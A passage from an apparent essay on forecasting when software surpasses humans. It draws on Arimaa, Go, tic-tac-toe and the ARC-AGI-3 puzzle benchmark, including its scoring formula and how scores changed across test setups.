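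Uberdude gave a similar explanation a year after the match, in the forum thread where hyperpape described getting stuck at Arimaa. Fotland had relied on the same inexperience among human players in 2003, when he predicted an early win for Bomb that never came. If Sharp had lost in 2015, a commentator could have explained that by Arimaa's youth too, saying that its players still had plenty of new strategies to discover. Because the game's youth could explain either result, it doesn't help a forecaster choose between them.

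The inexperience of Arimaa players supports a forecast only if someone attaches numbers to it before the match. For example, someone could have claimed that the players were only 100 points ahead because they were inexperienced, and that software was gaining 50 points a year on them. Someone else could have claimed that inexperience would let the players gain another 300 points before 2015. Either claim could have turned out to be wrong, but people explaining the result after the match didn't need to commit to either.

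By December 2015, the discussion chris0033547 started had moved on to software. One participant pointed to Darkforest2, a new Go program that combined a neural network with search, and thought software might soon overtake human players at Go. Another argued that Go suited neural networks. Like Grace, they based their views on watching the programs. They were right, and AlphaGo had already beaten Fan in private.

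### When one side cannot move

An attentive adult and a simple program can both play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so every game between them is a draw. Neither side can improve, and even a faster computer would not make the program the stronger player. Extending an earlier trend in software performance would wrongly predict that the program must eventually overtake people, because perfect play limits both.

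Most contests are less clear-cut. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the same thing will happen in forecasting world events, where software has come close to the best humans. If those humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, software will level off at or slightly above their level. If they are as far from the limit as chess champions turned out to be from perfect play, software will keep improving. Astral Codex Ten gives the second possibility about a 70% chance. In either case, the limit affects how large software's lead can eventually become more than when it overtakes the best humans, unless they have already reached the limit.

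ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games published in March 2026, fixes only the human side. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. People with no earlier experience of the games solved all 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each game, the human standard is the second-best result among ten first-time players. If a human needs H actions to complete a level and the program needs A, the program's score for that level is

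(H/A)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A program that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. Later levels count for more.

The standard is deliberately based on people's first attempt, so it would not change if they improved with practice. The forecast therefore depends entirely on how much the software can improve. The maximum score also hides further progress, because a program that needs half as many actions as the human scores no higher than one that needs the same number.

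The best program scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test was released. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend would put programs at the top of the scale by the end of the year. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard test conditions. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's own tools, it scored 99.9%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures in late October, so the projection had so far come true only with the adapted setup.

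In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score had similarly risen from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between actions and summarise older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A forecaster who compared the lower score with a later one obtained with those changes would count the change in conditions as progress.

Some of the progress may also be specific to this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the test's own games. Even with a fixed human baseline, programs'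 scores on one test can improve faster than the skill the test is meant to measure.
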